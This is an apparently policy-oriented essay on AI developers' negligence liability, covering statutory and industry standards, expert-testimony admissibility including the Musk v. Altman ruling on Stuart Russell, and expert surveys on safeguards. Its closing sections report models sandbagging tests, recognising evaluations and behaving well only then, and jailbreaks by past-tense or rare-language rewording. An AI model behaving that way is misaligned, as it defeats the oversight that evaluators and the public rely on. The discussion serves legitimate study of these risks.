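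Many violations do not count because the law's purpose must be linked to the injury. A federal statute in 1928 dealt with radio transmitters on ships, but Hand found it irrelevant to the tugs, which had needed receivers, because transmitters are for calling for help. Hurwitz and Lu discuss *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a man practising medicine without a licence injured a patient. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove negligence, since it had no logical connection with how he treated the patient.

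A precise statute is much more useful than a vague one for deciding whether there was a breach. Courts readily adopt a rule that vehicles must use headlights at night as the standard of care. A general duty to keep a workplace safe tends only to inform the jury's decision, and a statute requiring "reasonable safeguards" would still leave the jury to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

California's SB 53 is somewhere in between, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer committed to a particular test in its framework and then skipped it, a victim could argue for negligence per se, though the judge would have to find that the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Voluntary guidance from NIST would not support such an argument on its own. In California, an agency cannot create a duty of care unless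 the legislature has authorized it to.

### How courts treat published standards

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed technology tort decisions and found that an industry's agreed standard is rarely the main factor in deciding a case, although the sceptical argument also implies that it should be. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", then read the results and kept the 107 cases in which a standard mattered to the court's reasoning. The cases involved products ranging from ladders and forklifts to cars.

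An author and a research assistant summarized the cases, then gave the summaries and a detailed outline to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of both the survey and the discussion of AI. The article discloses this and includes some of the prompts. One prompt told the model that it had cited at least one case wrongly and asked it to find an example. An author then revised the draft, but at least one error remains. A footnote in the discussion of AI merges two surveyed cases, one from a Pennsylvania court and one from a federal court in New York, into a single case attributed to a Michigan court.

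Hurwitz and Lu say that their sample is not comprehensive, and it covers only reported decisions in which a standard was in dispute. Their main finding, that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and noncompliance "rarely sufficient by itself", therefore describes a pattern rather than a measured rate. The finding is more credible because it also fits the older law on custom.

*Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), one of the surveyed cases, shows the difference between a private standard and a legal requirement. The court treated an electrical safety code and the company's internal standards as evidence of whether the company had taken due care, but not as binding. The company had also failed to comply with a condition of a government permit, which contributed to a finding based on negligence per se.

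A legislature can make a standard decisive in a case. In 2003, Michigan's Supreme Court applied a state statute that protected the makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions. By contrast, in strict liability cases, which concern the product's safety rather than the maker's care, Pennsylvania courts do not let manufacturers defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry standards.

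In a case over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let the company rely on an engineering standard that classifies driving systems by their level of automation. Tesla wanted to show that its system was at a level that requires constant supervision by the driver. In 2025, the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Jurors could not have learned from the standard which safeguards Tesla should have added, because it only classified the technology.

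Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to matter first as evidence, partly because they are appearing before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. Railway companies, by contrast, developed standards for brakes and couplings after years of accidents and lawsuits, and Congress later wrote some of them into law. An expert could still use AI standards to explain what competent testing involves, or to show that a precaution was feasible. The article leaves open whether courts will be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough when jurors would otherwise have almost nothing to guide them.

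### Divided fields

Courts can find a breach without a consensus among experts, but Choi warns that they may do it badly in divided fields such as software development. Two juries could hear the same experts about the same monitoring system and reach opposite verdicts, and both verdicts could stand. Each jury would have applied the duty, but a developer reading the verdicts would not know whether to install the system.

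Choi gave reasons in 2024 why experts might agree more easily about AI than about software. Commercial developers used broadly similar techniques, and few people were building the most capable models. But early attempts at standards were vague. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework listed principles such as safety and fairness, left the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to measure risks reliably. A jury has much less evidence to rely on when experts can't agree on how to measure a risk. Experts who disagree only about how much risk is acceptable can still agree on what a test showed.

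The customary-care standard that Choi favours would still allow developers to be held liable for obviously unacceptable practices. Organizations in cybersecurity have begun to compile lists of the worst practices, and he thinks AI needs something similar.

Experts who disagree about which safeguards are best may well agree that some are clearly inadequate. Two witnesses might dispute whether a developer should test a model for three weeks or three months, yet both condemn a developer that did no testing. The law calls conduct this bad gross negligence, which the Judicial Council of California defines as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would do. A court would need much less agreement among experts to apply a statute that penalized only gross negligence than one that required reasonable care, but the narrower statute would leave more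 victims of ordinary carelessness without a remedy.

Courts that are unsure what counts as careful may also drop the question of care. Hurwitz and Lu point out that courts may impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault, when people use a technology before anyone understands its risks well, as with early aviation. According to Choi, strict liability encourages companies to use what they know about preventing harm, but if developers don't know how to prevent it at a sensible cost, liability only discourages them from releasing the model. Even so, developers who insist that nobody can tell what reasonable care requires may be strengthening the case for strict liability.

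### Judging with hindsight

Jurors in a negligence trial already know that the harm happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In the worm case, jurors would learn of $10 billion in damage before they considered whether the developer should have expected an attack. If the experts then gave wildly different estimates, jurors might decide that the developer should have expected one, because all they knew for certain was that an attack took place.

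Courts can partly address this by separating what people knew at the time from what they could have done. In a 2002 Mississippi case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the court held that a technical standard published in 1975 did not prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In a 2008 case about a lift, a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. This distinction will come up often with AI because developers frequently update their models and safeguards. If a developer releases a better filter in June, that suggests it could have built one by March, but not that it knew in March that it needed one.

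The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident. The four tows took shelter before the 1928 gale, so their masters made that decision without hindsight. In an AI case, similar evidence might be a rival's decision to delay a release over the same risk, or an internal memo recommending monitoring. A plaintiff with such evidence would depend less on an expert hired after the attack.

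### Penalties and fair notice

A claim for compensation concerns a loss that has already happened. If a court refused to decide the claim because experts disagreed, the victim would bear the loss, so refusing would favour the developer. When the state seeks a penalty before anyone is hurt, a court can reject it without leaving a victim uncompensated, and the legislature can then write a clearer rule.

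The doctrine of fair notice also limits penalties. The due process clauses of the US Constitution bar the government from punishing people under a law so vague that they could not reasonably have known what it prohibited. The doctrine also guards against arbitrary enforcement, since a vague law lets officials choose whom to pursue.

The Supreme Court has reached different results on laws that depended on what was reasonable. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case, the Court rejected the defendants' complaint that they could not know in advance which restraints of trade a jury would consider unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on whether they judge a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. But in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an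 "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. It said earlier cases were different because the wording or subject of those laws had provided some kind of standard.

A civil statute requiring reasonable safeguards would probably survive a claim that the whole law is too vague. Courts have long experience with reasonable care, and in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation and civil penalties than in criminal law. A developer would have a better chance if it contested a particular fine. It could argue that when it released the model, no rule, official guidance or common practice indicated that it needed the safeguard, and that qualified experts disagreed about it. A later section covers how courts have handled such arguments in data security.

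Courts draw a similar distinction in tort law when they consider punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages if the defendant complied with industry standards. Compliance suggests that the defendant didn't consciously disregard the danger, though the defendant may still have to compensate the victim.

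An injunction raises less of a notice problem than a fine, because the court tells the developer what to do before punishing it for disobedience. The judge would still need evidence that the safeguard was worth ordering. In a contract, the parties chose the vague words, so the constitutional objection to vagueness largely disappears, but an arbitrator may find the words just as hard to apply.

The argument from lack of consensus is therefore strongest when a fine is imposed before any harm has occurred, for omitting a safeguard that experts were still debating. It is weak against a fine for doing no testing at all, because hardly any expert would defend that omission. It fails as a general rule against claims for compensation, but a victim still has to find an expert whose evidence a judge will let the jury hear.

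## Will courts admit testimony from AI safety experts?

Courts will probably admit much of the testimony from AI safety experts, though they are likely to admit evidence of what a model can do more readily than predictions of catastrophe. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge excludes opinions that lack a reliable basis. A plaintiff who needs an expert to prove breach can lose without a trial if their only expert is excluded. A federal judge applied this reliability test to an AI safety researcher in March 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

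### The federal rule

Federal courts apply the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the side calling the witness must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
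- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The words "more likely than not" come from an amendment that took effect in December 2023. The committee behind it explained that many judges had wrongly left jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The committee also reworded the last requirement to stress that experts may not claim more than their data and methods support. A researcher who found that a monitor caught 90 percent of simulated attacks would need grounds for thinking that the simulations resembled real attacks before testifying that the monitor would catch 90 percent of real ones.

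To assess reliability, judges often start with five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993):

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

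General acceptance is therefore one factor among several, and an expert can testify in federal court without it. In *Daubert* the Court rejected an older test that required it. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, a judge may admit experts who use competing methods, including methods that only a recognised minority of scientists use. The side calling an expert has to show that the opinion is reliable, which is a lower bar than showing that it is correct. So the lack of agreement about AI safeguards, which the next section examines, does not automatically exclude an expert's testimony.

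Agreement among experts is not enough either. The Supreme Court later pointed out that general acceptance among astrologers would not make astrology reliable. A developer could similarly attack AI safety as a field by arguing that its tests don't measure what researchers think they do. But the committee observed in 2000 that judges rarely excluded experts, and that cross-examination was the usual remedy for "shaky but admissible evidence".

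### Experts who rely on experience

Many people who know about AI safeguards learned from practice, for instance by attacking models or running a safety team, and have published few experiments. The leading federal decision on witnesses whose expertise comes from experience is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 a tyre on a minivan blew out, and one passenger died in the resulting accident. The survivors sued the tyre's maker, relying on Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin.

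Carlson looked for four physical signs that someone had driven on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded. If he found fewer than two signs, and no rarer cause of the failure, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed slight traces of all four signs, which he dismissed as insignificant. Yet he could not tell from the wear whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The record contained no evidence that any other expert used his two-sign test. The trial judge excluded his testimony and gave judgment to the tyre maker without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

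The Court held that judges must screen every kind of expert, and may use the *Daubert* factors for experienced practitioners where they help. An expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional work. The Court noted that nobody had argued that Carlson would have reported a defect to Michelin on such grounds if he still worked there. A judge could similarly ask a former safety employee of an AI company whether they would have recommended delaying a release on the evidence they are now offering the jury.

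Carlson failed in *Kumho Tire* because he couldn't show that his examination of the tyre revealed the cause of this particular blowout, though nobody doubted that an expert can learn something by examining a tyre. AI safety researchers could easily have the same trouble with causation. A researcher may know a great deal about how monitoring catches attackers but have no reliable way to tell whether it would have caught the criminal in the case.

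Appeal courts give trial judges wide latitude in deciding whether to admit expert testimony, including which factors to use. Two judges could therefore treat similar safety testimony differently without either making a legal error.

### California's two tests

State courts have their own rules of evidence, and California's are important because major AI cases are in its state courts. The main decision on ordinary expert opinion is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court confirmed that judges should exclude opinions that are speculative, unsupported, or based on a type of material that experts can't reasonably rely on.

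Sargon was a small maker of dental implants that sued the university over a clinical study. It made a net profit of $101,000 in 1998, but its expert's projections would have supported an award of up to $1 billion. He assumed the company would have joined the six market leaders because, like them, it was innovative. He judged the leaders innovative because they sold the most. The trial judge excluded his testimony as circular and speculative, and the Supreme Court agreed. It also warned judges not to exclude experts merely because they can't be certain.

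California has a stricter test for new scientific techniques. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the California Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors identify a speaker by "voiceprint" because they had not shown that scientists generally accepted the method. The court kept the general acceptance requirement in *People v. Leahy* (1994), even though the federal courts had dropped theirs. The side offering the evidence must also prove that the witness followed correct scientific procedures in the particular case, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *People v. Reilly* (1987).

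Admission depends largely on the kind of evidence the AI safety expert offers. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Stoll* exempted a defence expert's psychological diagnosis from the test for new scientific techniques, even though it rested partly on standardized tests, because it was ordinary opinion that the other side could dispute. An appeal court later took the same view in a civil suit where, according to FindLaw's *Listen To The Experts?*, it reversed a trial judge who had excluded expert testimony that pesticide exposure caused the plaintiff's autism. That decision came before *Sargon*, so a judge today would also check whether the experts' reasons supported their conclusion.

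By analogy, *Kelly* probably would not apply to a researcher who draws on experience to criticise a developer's testing, but it probably would apply to one who uses a new tool that supposedly detects deception from a model's internal activity, since jurors might trust the tool much as they would trust a voiceprint machine. Automated capability tests are a less clear case, though developers would have good reason to argue that *Kelly* covers them. Even where *Kelly* applies, experts would have to agree only that the method works, not on what its results imply for safeguards.

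### Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court for abandoning its nonprofit mission. One of his experts was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on his testimony on 25 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell offered four opinions:

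1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything, despite the safety risks.
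4. If the risks of AI were not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four. In its motion, it called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to the same article. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views that lacked adequate scientific authority, Local News Matters reported.

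Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and allowed the first three opinions. OpenAI had objected that they were irrelevant, and Russell had offered no opinion on the company's specific safety practices. She held that the opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments to Musk by pursuing profit, because Musk's theory of the case depended on AI being powerful and risky. She also rejected the argument that the opinions were unfairly prejudicial when Musk was running an AI company of his own.

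OpenAI separately objected that the third opinion, on incentives, rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that Russell's long experience, including policy work on AI safety, gave him a sufficient basis. Russell had also cited the massive private investment in AI as evidence that companies had strong incentives.

She excluded the fourth opinion, on catastrophic risk. Russell had supported it with other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI argued that these were unsourced hearsay and that he had not analysed them himself. At the hearing, its lawyer attributed to Russell a figure of 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, or about 10 to 26 percent in total. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed, and that he did not adopt the probabilities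 as his own.

The judge ruled that an expert can't be a mere "conduit" for what other people have said out of court. She added that where the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. OpenAI's lawyer had warned that jurors might fear for themselves and their families.

The ruling does not exclude all other testimony about catastrophe. Russell's fourth opinion contained no number, and the judge objected to the borrowed numbers used to support it. If an expert had calculated a probability and could defend the method, a judge would have to assess that method, though the objection that such testimony could frighten the jury would still apply.

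In the same order, the judge admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, that attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had used no "accepted methodology". The judge rejected that objection because the facts were relatively novel and start-ups are difficult to value. Wazzan had listed his factors, such as Musk's share of the early funding, and explained how each led to his estimate. She left it to the jury to weigh the complaint that he had cherry-picked those factors. A safety expert in a young field could cite this part of the order to show that a method need not be established if the expert explains it properly.

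Russell testified on 4 May. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), he told jurors about cybersecurity threats, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and winner-take-all pressure in the race to AGI. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety" but did not assess OpenAI's internal safety policies.

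AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two weeks later, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the case, so the outcome doesn't show how much Russell's testimony proved.

Because Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat testimony about safeguards. The federal rule lets an expert teach jurors general principles without applying them to the case, and so does California law, according to the First District Appellate Project's *Appellate Claims Related to Expert Testimony* (2026). Testimony like Russell's could help show that a developer should have foreseen a danger, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that a careful developer would have used the missing safeguard.

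### Four kinds of safety testimony

Testimony about a reproducible evaluation of what a model can do should be the easiest to admit. Suppose an expert gives a model the same hacking task 100 times under a written procedure, and it succeeds 30 times. Another team can repeat the test, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. The expert can answer the *Daubert* questions about testing, error and controls, and publication would help with peer review. In California, if *Kelly* applied, the expert would also have to show that people in the field generally accept the procedure and that the expert followed it correctly. That could be difficult if the developer has since retired the version of the model that caused the harm.

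But the margin of error describes only that task. It doesn't measure how often a good score means a criminal could carry out a real attack, and researchers still dispute how valid such evaluations are. A judge might admit the success rate but exclude the expert's claim that the model was "capable of shutting down a power grid", because the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. If a red-teamer testifies that she got the model to write a working worm in six hours, she can prove it with her logs, and the other side can try to repeat the attack. One success shows that the weakness existed, but not how many criminals would have found it or whether a careful developer should have. To give an opinion on those questions, she would have to explain how her experience supports it, as *Kumho Tire* requires. A judge would probably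 trust her more if she had reported the weakness before the lawsuit, since courts consider whether an expert's opinion grew out of independent research or was developed for the trial. A red-teamer who testifies for the developer that she found no weakness has a harder task, because she must show that she searched thoroughly enough to have found one.

An expert who compares developers' practices usually has no experiment to offer, but judges regularly accept industry experience as a basis for testimony. Meeting the requirement of sufficient facts is harder. A former employee may know one company well and the others only from published policies, which can leave out how the safeguards work in practice. The companies must also be comparable. An expert who measured a small developer against the three richest ones would have to explain why, or face the objection that defeated Sargon's expert. Sargon's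 expert also reasoned in a circle, and an AI expert could do the same by calling a company's safeguards good because it has had no accidents, then citing the company as proof that good safeguards prevent accidents. If the comparison relies on a published standard, the judge may first have to decide whether the standard would help jurors or mislead them, a question that Hurwitz and Lu found courts often face.

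Forecasts of catastrophe do worst on the *Daubert* factors. Nobody can measure their error rate by repeating the event, and there are no agreed standards for making them. An expert would do best to build the estimate from steps that a judge can check. In the invented worm case, the victims' expert might have reached the 1.2 percent chance of an attack without monitoring as follows. Company records show 300 users a year asking for help with self-spreading malware. Tests suggest that 2 percent of them would obtain a working worm, which makes six worms. Past incidents suggest that one worm in 500 does $10 billion of damage, so six worms give a 1.2 percent chance of an attack on that scale.

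The last step probably has the least data behind it. If the true figure were one worm in 5,000, the chance of an attack would fall to 0.12 percent. Even a perfect monitor would then prevent only $12 million of expected damage, less than its $20 million cost, so leaving it out would not have been negligent. The federal committee's notes quote a decision under which any unreliable step makes the whole opinion inadmissible, so setting out the steps also gives the developer's lawyers more to attack. In *Sargon*, the California Supreme Court quoted an older warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness" where jurors' common sense offers little protection.

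A state seeking an injunction before anyone is hurt would depend heavily on an estimate of this kind. A judge deciding without a jury would not need to worry about frightening jurors, but would still have to find the estimate reliable.

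## On which safeguards do AI safety experts agree?

AI safety experts mostly agree on the kinds of safeguard frontier developers should use. They agree much less on how much of each is enough, and evidence that the safeguards work is limited. In the invented worm case, the developer had no monitoring system at all, so testimony that careful developers monitor how people use their models would be strong evidence of breach.

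Suppose instead that the developer had spent $2 million on a system that scanned one request in ten. The victims would have to show that it should have spent another $18 million to scan every request. The extra spending would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of a $10 billion attack by more than 0.18 of a percentage point. An expert can't establish a reduction of that size from a general agreement that developers should monitor their models.

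### Which safeguards developers should use

The clearest evidence of agreement comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). It reports a spring 2023 survey of specialists on 50 practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied (55.4 percent). About half of the respondents worked at such companies, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

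On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed that companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6 percent disagreed. Support reached 98 percent for seven practices:

- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning audits of the model by third parties
- hiring outside red teams
- restricting how people can use it
- monitoring it after release
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

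Only one practice, notifying rival companies before a release, failed to win a majority.

Company employees were more supportive than academics, with an average rating of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. A developer would therefore find it hard to dismiss the list as the demands of outsiders. But the respondents spoke only for themselves, and some companies may have had few respondents. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI.

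Even if all 41 people who didn't answer the survey had opposed testing for dangerous capabilities, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54 percent, would still have supported it. The choice of whom to invite is a more serious weakness than the missing replies. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in the safety and governance of advanced AI, and acknowledged a probable bias towards experts they already knew. They suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

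Researchers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe were unlikely to be on such a list. Many might still favour testing and monitoring, since both also catch ordinary faults and crimes. They would probably disagree with the listed experts about how much a developer should spend on preventing a pandemic.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports an August 2024 survey on whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent of respondents thought that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release, 62 to 87 percent for third-party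 audits, and 51 to 84 percent for filtering dangerous requests and answers. At least 91 percent considered each measure technically feasible.

This sample was broader in that it included specialists in discrimination and democratic processes. But only 76 of the 303 people invited completed the survey. Even the highest level of support, 91 percent, represents about 69 people, or 23 percent of those invited. People from industry made up 17.2 percent of those invited but 7.9 percent of respondents (six people).

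The questions also limit what a witness could do with the answers. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. They did not ask respondents to weigh the costs, and they warned that calling a measure effective does not mean supporting its adoption. In terms of the Hand formula, most respondents thought that each of the leading measures would lower the probability of harm, but they did not estimate by how much or whether the reduction would justify the costs.

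More recent studies have focused on risks and research priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The panel held developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, chiefly responsible for addressing most of the 24 risks in the study. This could support an argument that developers owe a duty of care, which they seldom contest, but it doesn't show what the duty requires.

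The panel also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance if companies and governments added no new safety measures, but only five if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The panel evidently expected safeguards to help, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which ones would work, and proposed a separate Delphi study to find out. They also cautioned that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI risk. A witness who repeated the panel's probabilities in court would invite the objection that succeeded against Stuart Russell, who had relied on other people's estimates.

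In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers priorities for research on AI reliability and security, nine experts gave similar ratings to the importance of overseeing and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), with a variance of 0.50. The variance was 2.95 among the seven experts who rated research into the internal features and circuits of models. Both groups are tiny. If experts agree that monitoring needs more research, that may well be because they think present methods fall short.

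*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that experts in the United States and China, if asked which methods best address each AI risk, would give many contradictory answers with no clear majority, though their views should converge as the risks become more apparent. Nobody has run such a survey. The prediction is compatible with the earlier results, because people who would all agree with 27 measures may still choose different ones as the most promising.

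The broadest recent statement is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege" (an agent gets access only to what its task requires) and "interruptibility" (people can stop it). The organisers revised the text after comments from participants but published no vote, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed with any part of it. They also noted that the evidence is considerably more mature for some of the ten principles than for others.

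An expert could use this evidence to testify that specialists widely recommended a particular kind of safeguard by a certain date. Given the 2023 survey, a developer that released a frontier model in 2025 without testing it for dangerous capabilities could hardly claim that such testing was a new idea.

### How much is enough

Agreement in the 2023 survey was high partly because its statements did not specify quantities. Respondents endorsed "appropriate" restrictions on use and "adequate" measures against espionage. They agreed that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, and that "a significant fraction" of employees should work on safety. These terms are as open to interpretation as "reasonable". Schuett and colleagues recognised that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but considered it "a feature, not a bug", because later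 work could fill in the details.

A few days before the survey closed, 21 people attended a workshop on what was preventing best practices from emerging. They mentioned the lack of suitable criteria for audits and capability tests, and how fast the field was changing. They also mentioned liability, since a company that discloses a risk may later have that disclosure used against it in a lawsuit. The threat of a suit can therefore discourage companies from producing the information that would clarify the standard of care.

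One statement did specify a level of security: a company's information security should keep pace with its models' capabilities and eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. Respondents gave it an average of 1.4 on the scale from −2 to 2, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". But the statement set no date, so a developer whose weights were stolen in 2026 could accept it and argue that it did not yet need to match intelligence agencies.

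Experts also gave weaker support to treating a company's internal use of a model like a public release, with its own risk assessment. That practice averaged 1.0, compared with 1.7 for monitoring models after release. In 2023, few companies had agents doing much of their internal work. The Singapore report has more on this subject, but it mostly lists unsolved problems, such as how to verify that the AI systems now supervising other AI systems are trustworthy.

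Experts haven't settled how much risk is acceptable either. The most authoritative review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues found that when a developer decides the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision before release. Casper and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out agreed risk thresholds.

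This gap is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a court. A regulator that wants to stop dangerous releases has to decide how much risk makes a release dangerous, and expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for the public. In a negligence case, the jury can apply the Hand formula to a missing safeguard without deciding what total risk society should tolerate. But the court does need evidence of what additional testing or monitoring would have achieved, and the surveys contain none.

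Experts agree somewhat more on what a competent test looks like. According to Casper and colleagues, an evaluation report should record the version of the system, the task and its setting, the criteria for success, and how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. It should also state the assumptions that connect the test results to a real risk. An expert could use this list to criticise a developer that tested the wrong version of a model or made little effort to get good performance out of it, but not to decide whether 100 attempts at a task were enough.

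### Whether evaluations measure what they claim to

Experts can't easily agree on how much testing is enough while they disagree about what the tests measure. Choi quotes NIST, which acknowledged in its January 2023 framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A developer's lawyers could quote that statement to challenge almost any witness who testified that a particular score proved a model dangerous, or that a better-designed test would have proved it.

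In July 2026, Casper and colleagues still called AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". By August, the White House had announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models, which it is not releasing to the public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). An agreed federal method could have given witnesses on both sides a common reference, but outside experts can't rely on a framework they haven't seen.

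Bengio and colleagues describe three weaknesses in current evaluations. Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answers through shortcuts, which inflates its score. Good scores also fail to predict behaviour in ordinary use. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores barely changed. Finally, testers can't anticipate everything. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when someone put the same request in the past tense.

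Red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they attempt and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues also cite research that questions whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

Because of these weaknesses, a victim who sues and can point to an alarming test result from before the release has stronger evidence than a developer that relies on a reassuring one. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it is capable of doing so, whatever else is wrong with the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have been prompted clumsily or have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

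The reassuring results have become harder to trust because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently included statements that it seemed to be in a test, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Casper and colleagues, who describe the case, write that this ability has clearly undermined some evaluations already, but that it is unclear how well future models will recognise carefully designed ones.

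Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model would disable safety controls if it could. The developer runs a test that exposes nine out of ten such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if half of such models would recognise the test and behave well during it, the test would expose only 45 percent of them, and the chance after a pass would still be nearly 6 percent. A developer that ignored this possibility would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

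Nobody knows how often AI models recognise that they are being tested, so an expert who said half the time would be giving an opinion. Experts do agree that models sometimes recognise tests and that testers must allow for this. A court could reasonably expect a developer in late 2026 to have looked for signs that its model had recognised a test, even if witnesses disagreed about what the developer should have done after finding them.

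### Whether the safeguards prevent harm

Evidence about the safeguards themselves is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) stated that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that attempts to get around safeguards were succeeding less often, but still at a relatively high rate. Users can sometimes obtain a harmful answer by rewording a request, splitting it into small steps or writing it in a language that was rare in the training data.

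Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical standards of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say this makes it harder to set standards for testing and to assign liability. In the worm case, an expert who testified that monitoring would have cut the risk by exactly 1 percentage point would be claiming more precision than the field can support.

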